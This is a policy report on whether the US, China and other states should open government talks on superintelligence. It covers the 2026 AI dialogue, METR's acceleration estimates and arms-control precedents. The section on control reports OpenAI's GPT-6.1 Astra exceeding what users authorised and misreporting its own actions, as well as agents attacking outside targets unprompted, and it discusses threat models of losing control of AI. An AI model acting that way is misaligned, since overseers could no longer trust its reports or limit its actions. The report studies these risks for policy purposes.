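# Opening Government Talks with China and Other States on Superintelligence

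## What superintelligence-readiness means and which talks already exist

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No developer has announced such a system, but governments have begun talks on the technology that might lead to it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, opened an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, and Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials, companies and researchers disagree about whether such talks should address superintelligence itself, how soon, and with what aim.

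To meet this definition, a system must outdo the best specialists at nearly everything people do with their minds, from research and programming to planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow to count. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term company leaders often use, requires only roughly the range of abilities a human has. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay on why China and the US should work together on AI safety, Xiao Qian (2026) observes that the heads of leading AI companies in both countries now talk more openly about preparing for AGI. Nobody knows whether the step from AGI to superintelligence would take decades or months.

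Superintelligence-readiness means having the information, plans, institutions and agreements a government would need if superintelligence came within years. The information covers who is training frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), how much computing power ("compute") the training uses, and how the models behave in tests. The plans would include what officials do on the day a developer reports loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions. The institutions are the offices and trained staff that would carry out the plans. A government can do much of this alone, and without believing that superintelligence is likely, much as health ministries prepare for pandemics that may not come. But it cannot make agreements alone, and it can learn only so much about a rival's intentions without asking.

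### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, people speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between people outside government, such as academics, former officials and business people. Track 1.5 talks also include some serving officials, who attend in a private capacity.

All three kinds exist between the US and China. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). A Track 1.5 series that began in 2023 held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think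 tanks among the participants, with the Asia Society on the American side. The agenda included AI, trade and political trust.

Unofficial talks are easy to start and disown, so they can continue when official relations are bad. Participants can try out definitions and proposals that a serving official could not safely voice. But the talks cannot bind anyone. A consensus paper from an unofficial group represents only the views of the people who wrote it, and a government that likes the paper still has to adopt it.

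China also holds official AI talks with other states. Chinese and British officials held an AI dialogue in May 2025. The Cabinet Office and the science and trade departments took part for Britain. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions the opportunities and challenges of AI, each side's policies and continued exchanges.

### One dialogue with two names

The US–China AI dialogue began in trade talks. American and Chinese economic teams met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, and on 21 September China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they had discussed AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade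 consultation mechanism. The two governments had already held an AI dialogue outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024. The New York session also explains why the summit documents of the following days refer to a "next exchange" of a body that those documents were only then founding.

There are two such documents, one from each government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed on Saturday, with AI as the seventh of its eight points. On AI, the documents match word for word except for the term for the technology and one preposition.

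| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

The American term "super intelligence" comes from Trump, who uses it in place of "artificial intelligence," a phrase he dislikes. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which sets the two official texts side by side, explains that the new term simply refers to AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

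In official American usage since September 2026, "SI" covers both customer-service chatbots and systems that could outthink every living scientist, so a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" need not be about superintelligence. The White House writes the term as two words and researchers usually write it as one, but the spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning is intended. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about the dialogue on 10 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described its subject as "superintelligence", in one word and in quotation marks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) inserted "superintelligence" after Bessent's "SI" as an explanation.

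Reports of the Shenzhen meeting differed in the same way. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, while B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report relaying Reuters' account of the same interview, has artificial intelligence instead. The Danish version is closer to what the administration means by "superintelligence".

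Neither text shows that Washington and Beijing have already made superintelligence a topic of talks, although the name, taken literally, suggests it. Both texts leave room for the topic, since "risks related to AI" is broad enough to include the risk that someone builds a superintelligent system and loses control of it. Refusals need the same careful reading. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of "SI", which is a position on AI rules in general. An official can infer little from it about how he would respond to a proposal that concerned superintelligence alone.

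### The argument for talking now

The case for immediate talks has five steps. Each one depends on a decision that an official would have to make anyway.

1. *Superintelligence may come soon.* The argument needs a serious possibility within years, not a confident forecast. Officials test it when they judge how close the danger is.
2. *It endangers every state, including the one that builds it.* This belongs to the same judgement, because a danger can be close without being shared.
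3. *One state cannot manage the danger alone.* Officials must ask which other states could cause the harm or help prevent it, and whether anyone could check that those states were keeping their word.
4. *Agreements take time.* This bears on the choice of when to start: at once, later, or after gaining a lead.
5. *So governments should talk now.* The conclusion also depends on what talks cost, on whether each side has someone who can commit it, and on what the agenda contains.

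Much depends on which kind of danger the second step refers to. An AI system that escapes its makers' control threatens every country, including the one that built it, so rivals share a reason to prevent it. But if the danger is that one state will use superintelligence to dominate the others, a government that expects to be that state has much less reason to negotiate. Many people worry about both. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation between the US and China, and has also warned that China must not become the dominant AI power.

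Specialists on both sides have endorsed the third step. A consensus paper from the National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025), based on an October 2025 dialogue between American and Chinese delegations, says AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which announces a May 2026 event, makes the point in nearly the same terms. This is weak evidence of what governments think, since people who join such dialogues tend to favour cooperation already. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) gives a stronger reason: AI systems developed in one country can affect outcomes around the world, and the US and China together account for most of the advances. On that view, an agreement between the two states would cover much of the problem, but not all of it.

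Even if the first four steps hold, the fifth follows only if starting talks early does more good than harm. Talks could leak useful information to a rival, slow preparations at home, or give one side cover while it races ahead. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether the benefits outweigh these risks, and people who share the same fear of superintelligence reach different answers.

### What "immediate talks" could mean

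People who argue about immediate talks often mean different things by "talks." Talks could involve exchanging views, discussing limits on superintelligence, or making commitments, and a government can sensibly agree to one of these and refuse another.

In an exchange of views, officials describe the risks they see and the precautions they take, without making commitments. Both September texts give this as the purpose of the US–China AI dialogue. Bessent's examples in November were of the same sort: best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge of the technology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting the talks to a modest, non-negotiated exchange among officials and technical experts that avoids anything like arms control. It would also exclude export controls,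 the rules that limit the sale or remote use of advanced chips and chip-making tools. A government could accept this proposal without trusting the other side very much, but the talks would not address whether states might restrain superintelligence.

A discussion of limits would include superintelligence. Governments might ask whether any state should build it before certain safety conditions hold, or how much compute a single training run may use. They might also look for red lines, kinds of AI behaviour or development that the parties agree must not happen. Governments can discuss a limit without accepting it, but American officials have been wary of where such a discussion might lead. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US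 and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In the same statement he backed dialogue on "super intelligence", but given how his government uses the term, he was supporting talks about AI in general.

Some commitments demand much more than others. A confidence-building measure, such as a notification or a visit, lowers the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's capabilities. The planned incident channel, through which one government would warn another of a serious AI incident, is one such measure. A promise to stop training models above some size would be far more demanding, and it would need verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

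In September 2026 the US and China agreed to exchange views on AI and committed to a communication channel, but neither official text mentions limits. Two governments can therefore be in regular contact about AI, with a working hotline, without ever having discussed whether anyone should build superintelligence, a question that is still open between Washington and Beijing.

### The talks so far

The official record is short enough to set out event by event.

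- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and both the US and China took part and signed its declaration. Later that month President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024, Geneva.** American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that it produced no joint statement and no specific project, and it had no second session.
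- **16 November 2024, Lima.** Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **13–15 May 2026, Beijing.** Trump paid a state visit to China. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
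- **September 2026, New York and Washington.** The economic teams held their first AI session in New York, on the weekend before the summit. During Xi's visit of 23–25 September the two sides established the US–China AI dialogue and agreed to set up the incident channel.
- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi discussed AI beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and, by Trump's account, favoured at least minimal guardrails.
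- **Mid-December 2026, Miami.** The US will host the G20 summit of major economies. Xi and Trump have said that they intend to attend each other's summits, so Miami could bring their fourth meeting of the year.

These dates lend some support to the claim that agreements take time. Six months passed between the Biden–Xi decision to hold talks and the single session in Geneva, and another 28 months passed before the session in New York. The second gap is weak evidence of how long talks need, because nobody was negotiating for most of it. The four months between the Beijing summit and New York are more useful evidence, because both presidents wanted a dialogue during that time. Taking four months to arrange one session matters much more if superintelligence is two years away than if it is twenty.

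It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue was held as a separate meeting. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what the dialogue might cover, reported a member of the Chinese negotiating side as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to advance specific questions in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed the talks as forthcoming. As of 5 December, no public report of a round separate from Shenzhen has come to light. Officials may have met quietly in the last days of November, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised round.

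The second possibility would leave much undone. B.T. reports that when Trump was asked what he meant by a minimal level of guardrails, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The Chinese negotiator had wanted to use November to work out such details, starting with what the two governments would count as a major risk.

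## Judging whether the danger is close enough and shared enough

Forecasters disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, and an official deciding whether to raise it with a rival government cannot settle that dispute. The official needs only to judge roughly whether AI is improving fast enough that superintelligence could come within years, whether its makers could control it, and whether a failure in one country would harm the others.

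### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed public evidence on pace comes from a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The question matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If that process takes hold, forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate the pace of AI progress.

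METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

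The main published measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. METR analysed scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, including scores for models the company had not released. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

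When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The lower figure is a useful check for officials, since a danger that depends on the whole industry may be approaching more slowly than they would infer from Anthropic's numbers.

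METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It found that AI systems could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

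Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and a government worried about a race should take it seriously, but the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgement. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

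A company's public reports can also give a milder picture than its private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

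Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges Congress to obtain the full METR report, by subpoena if necessary. An American official who doubts the factor of two could start there, an option the public lacks, and would not need Beijing's consent. Inside access is increasingly needed because tests of public models are becoming a poorer substitute for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

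### From pace to a date

METR estimates how fast AI is advancing, but an official also needs a rough idea of how far it is from superintelligence. Suppose a ministry's advisers think superintelligence is eight years away at the old pace. It would be about six years away at 1.3 times that pace, four at twice the pace, and less than three at three times. The eight years would still be a guess, because no score on Epoch's index marks the point at which a system becomes superintelligent.

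The arithmetic also depends on the new pace holding steady. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it may not. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and writes in a personal capacity. She infers from the factor of two how much work AI must now be doing.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods. Growth in compute has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra rounds this to two to three times.

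Researchers find better methods by thinking and by running experiments, which need compute. In Cotra's simple model, thinking and experiments matter equally, so if compute for experiments stays fixed, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

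If AI already multiplies research labour by ten, better AI should multiply it further, and what Cotra calls the "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The result is also very sensitive to its starting assumptions. If the true acceleration is 1.3 instead of 2, and methods supplied half of past progress, the same model implies only about two and a half times as much labour. Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic staff report, but this is weak support because the highest staff estimates, around twelve times, came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

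Bottlenecks, such as tasks that AI still does badly or a shortage of compute for experiments, could keep the acceleration from compounding. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though he concedes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some well-informed people have therefore underestimated the speed-up, which is a reason not to rule out short timelines.

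Company leaders' forecasts fall within most governments' planning horizons, but they concern AGI rather than superintelligence. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects full AGI within two to three years. On 25 November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The two men are predicting different things, and both lead work at a company that gains investment and talent when people expect AGI soon. Their forecasts are still some evidence, since both have seen unreleased models.

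Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Misleading investors in such a filing risks legal trouble, so the statement deserves more weight than one made in an interview.

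All this makes it hard for an official to confidently defend the claim that superintelligence won't come within ten years. That is enough for the first step of the argument for talks, even though it doesn't establish that superintelligence will come by 2030.

### What developers report about control

A fast pace would matter less if developers could reliably control what they build. In the autumn of 2026, two leading companies each held something back because neither was satisfied that it could do this.

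On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it kept within what users had authorised and how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People can supervise such a system only if it stays within its instructions and reports honestly what it did. OpenAI made a model more capable and found it worse on both counts. It caught the problem before release and brought out a later version,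 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was meant to give the company time to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to align the model's behaviour more closely with its makers' intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees towards alignment and related work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to improve future ones.

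Admissions that cost a company money are better evidence than its general statements about risk. But caution can also benefit a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that he encourages them to say so to the employers they turned down. Critics also consider the sacrifice small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that he can hardly find words for how inadequate the 14-day wait is. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

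These cases show that leading developers do not yet know how to make their models dependably obedient and honest, but they do not show that a superintelligent system would escape. Whether one would depends on how quickly alignment research advances, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about how much time that research needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the research will need many years of slower development.

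The case for diplomacy depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. If the work takes only a year or two, a country with a lead that long could in principle slow down alone and still finish first. If it takes many years, no country has a long enough lead, and Lifland concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, as the third step of his September plan, but considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

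### The case that institutions set the pace

Other researchers think the whole discussion puts too much weight on what models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this slower change will set the pace of AI's effects.

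Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. A drug that AI discovers in a day still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Many people who expect superintelligence nevertheless say it will soon cure nearly all diseases. Kapoor and colleagues see the delay as a problem to work on, and ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and are just as critical of those who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged.

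Their second argument is that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid. They see a "growing chasm" on long, open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test with improved models, and they should, because several developers have released stronger ones since the summer.

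This is consistent with METR's factor of two, which covers only well-specified tasks. The dispute is over what kind of task makes up most AI research. If researchers mostly write code and run experiments with clear scores, METR's measurement covers most of the work that matters. If progress depends on choosing which questions to ask, the acceleration could fade as the easily scored work runs out. METR's estimate that AI already drives most of the speed-up fits the first possibility, while its finding that AI cannot yet do the most important parts of model training alone fits the second.

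Kapoor and colleagues favour policies that build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as better-defended computer networks. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on aligning models or limiting who has them. The wider outlook goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent entity.

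Slow institutions delay benefits that have to pass through them, as a new drug must pass through a regulator, but they do much less to delay harms. A criminal group with a capable hacking tool can attack a hospital without waiting for it to reorganise, and a system that its makers have lost control of could do harm without anyone adopting it. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that defenders will have the same tools, which is why they want to spend money on defence now.

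Their position is compatible with talks between governments, but it changes what the talks should be for. A government that holds it would have little interest in a ceiling on training compute, and even less in an agreement that tried to reserve powerful AI for two countries. It would have good reason to exchange information on protecting power grids, detecting outbreaks and learning from accidents. It would also feel less urgency, because it would expect the world to have some time to react after a capability appears.

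### Which dangers rivals share

To help tell which dangers it shares with a rival, a government can ask whether it would be better off if the rival became better at preventing the harm.

| Danger | Who suffers if one state fails to prevent it | Interests of rival governments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Potentially every state, including the builder | Shared |
| Biological misuse by non-state groups | Any state the disease reaches | Shared |
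| Cyber misuse by non-state groups | Any state with connected networks | Partly shared, as states also attack each other's networks |
| Accidental military escalation | Both sides in the confrontation, and perhaps others | Shared, though neither wants to give up useful weapons |
| Theft of models | Depends on the thief | Shared against criminals, opposed when a rival is the thief |
| Job losses | Mainly the state's own workers | Similar at home, with little to bargain over |
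| Decisive advantage for one state | Every state except the winner | Opposed |

Loss of control passes the test most clearly. If a Chinese company lost control of a system that could copy itself across the internet, American networks would be exposed within hours, and Chinese networks would be just as exposed if an American company did. In his September essay, written after OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unprompted, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast may be wrong, but such a botnet would spread beyond the country whose company had caused it.

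The danger from biological misuse is also shared, because a pathogen spreads regardless of who released it. Each government gains when the other's companies stop their models from helping terrorists make one. The governments' interests overlap only partly on cyber misuse. Both would like criminals to have weaker tools, but both have agencies that want stronger ones, so they could cooperate against criminal gangs without addressing state espionage.

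Whether governments share an interest in preventing model theft depends on who the thief is. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to obtain a frontier model. But a state that is behind may gain a great deal by stealing one from the state ahead, and would lose by helping to improve that state's security. On job losses, governments may learn from each other's retraining schemes or tax changes, but a layoff in Ohio does China little direct harm, and neither government needs a promise from the other before acting.

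Decisive advantage, a lead in AI so great that one state could impose its will on the rest, fails the test of a shared danger because a state can use its rival's caution to get ahead. Even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone has reason to hurry if it fears the other side will win, and hurrying makes an accident more likely.

The strength of this pull depends on what governments believe they would win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a modest lead in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the US came close to an overwhelming advantage, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

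Bauschard's last question connects the dangers. Superintelligence can give a state a decisive advantage only if the state can control it and turn it into power before others respond. Evidence that developers struggle with control makes the first condition less likely to be met. Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow institutions makes the second less likely. If they are right, winning is worth less and harm will probably come more slowly. An official who finds either point convincing has more reason to expect common ground with a rival, provided the rival finds it convincing too.

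### How probable the danger must be

An official can now compare a cheap step with a costly one. A step is worth taking when

*p × r × L > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the danger arrives within the planning period, *r* is the share of the danger that the step would remove, *L* is the loss if the danger comes about, and *C* is the cost of the step. Equivalently, *p* has to be higher than *C* divided by *r × L*.

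The rule can justify talks at a much lower probability of catastrophe than it requires for limits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a year of talks costs 1 unit and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. If talks would remove only one-hundredth of the danger, they are worth holding when a catastrophe is more than 1% likely. If strict limits on training would remove half of the danger but cause a loss of 2,000 units through lost growth, slower medical progress and enforcement, a catastrophe would have to be more than 40% likely to justify them.

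The share *r* depends partly on whether both sides fear the danger. If only one country accepts the limits, its rival carries on, and the limits might remove a tenth of the danger instead of half. The expected benefit would then be only 1,000 units even if catastrophe were certain, which is too little to justify the 2,000 units. Where interests are opposed, *r* may be close to zero for talks too, because the rival has no reason to act on anything it hears. An improbable danger that both sides fear can therefore be a better subject for talks than a very probable one on which their interests are opposed.

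Some people distrust this calculation when the possible loss includes human extinction, because a large enough *L* seems to justify any step, however improbable the loss. But unilateral restraint might hand superintelligence to a reckless rival, and that outcome belongs in *C* and may be just as large. Häggström compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is, and says the driver must stop. Not knowing where the edge is does strengthen the case for caution, but his analogy leaves out rival developers, who are Amodei's main reason for not stopping.

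Suppose an official who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues puts the chance of a superintelligence catastrophe in the next ten years at 5%. On these numbers, that official should favour talks but reject limits. Another official, who trusts Cotra's extrapolation and doubts that anyone can control the result, might say 50%, and should favour talks, as well as limits if the rival also accepts them. The two agree about opening talks despite a tenfold difference in their forecasts. But if leaked information and slower preparation at home raised the harm from talks from one unit to twenty, the threshold for favouring talks would rise from 1% to 20%, and the first official should oppose them.

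## Choosing when to start: now, later or after gaining a lead

Officials who support talks can disagree about when to hold them. Washington and Beijing already have a general dialogue on AI, so they must decide when to add superintelligence to the agenda. A government can raise it now, wait until it knows better what it wants to discuss, or build a lead in AI first and then offer terms.

### Starting now

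Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden from 2021 to 2025, draws on his experience of negotiating with China on AI to argue for starting early. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, though hardly any reasonable person would argue against human control. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to break visibly with Moscow to agree. If a promise that requires little of either side takes a year, a promise to limit the most valuable technology either country has will probably take longer.

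Sullivan wants the United States to keep competing. He says he worked hard in office to keep the American lead, and he thinks diplomacy is necessary because the competition is so intense. He expects official engagement to be modest at first. He is also partly defending his own record, although he concedes that the 2024 Geneva meeting produced no significant results.

Others would ask for more at the start. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wanted the two sides to share their worries about loss of control and begin discussing how to slow AI development, though it said no one should expect a treaty from the talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would restrict the scale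 of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's safe systems. An agreement on that scale would need much more negotiation than a joint statement, so its supporters have the most reason to start early.

An early start may also reach governments and companies before their positions harden. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that Beijing showed no sign of a crash programme to build it. Chinese companies' attitudes have since changed. *Trump on superintelligence*, by Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies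 now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, a limit on superintelligence would disrupt few of their plans today but could disrupt many in two years.

Positions can also soften. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In another year, Beijing might be more worried and easier for American officials to deal with. The risk that positions will harden is therefore a weaker reason to start soon than the time negotiations take.

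Advocates of starting now also fear that if governments wait, the first serious talks will take place during an emergency. Officials who had never discussed loss of control would then have to agree on what the term means while deciding whether they were under attack.

### How long agreements have taken

Nuclear arms control is the best-known record of how long rivals take to limit a dangerous technology. The table compares the 2024 statement with two Cold War agreements, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and SALT I, which resulted from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

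| Agreement | What it did | Formal talks began | Signed or issued | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months |
| SALT I | Limited Soviet and American missile launchers and missile defences | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| US–China statement | Affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No formal opening | November 2024 | More than a year, by Sullivan's account |

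The test-ban negotiators spent most of their time on how to verify a ban on underground tests, and they never resolved it. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States and Britain wanted. In August 1962 the two Western governments offered a draft treaty that did not cover underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders on both sides that October. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in under two weeks, working from a text much like the 1962 draft.

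This history suggests that a crisis is not always a bad time to meet. The crisis gave leaders a strong reason to settle, and without it they might have argued about inspections for years longer. But they could settle quickly only because their diplomats had already learned which ban each side could accept.

SALT I shows how technology can advance faster than a negotiation. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks in early 1967. Moscow did not agree to a date until mid-1968, and Johnson called off the opening when Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August. In 1970, with the talks under way, the US began deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union deployed similar missiles a few years later. Henry Kissinger, who directed the American side, later said he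 wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of these missiles.

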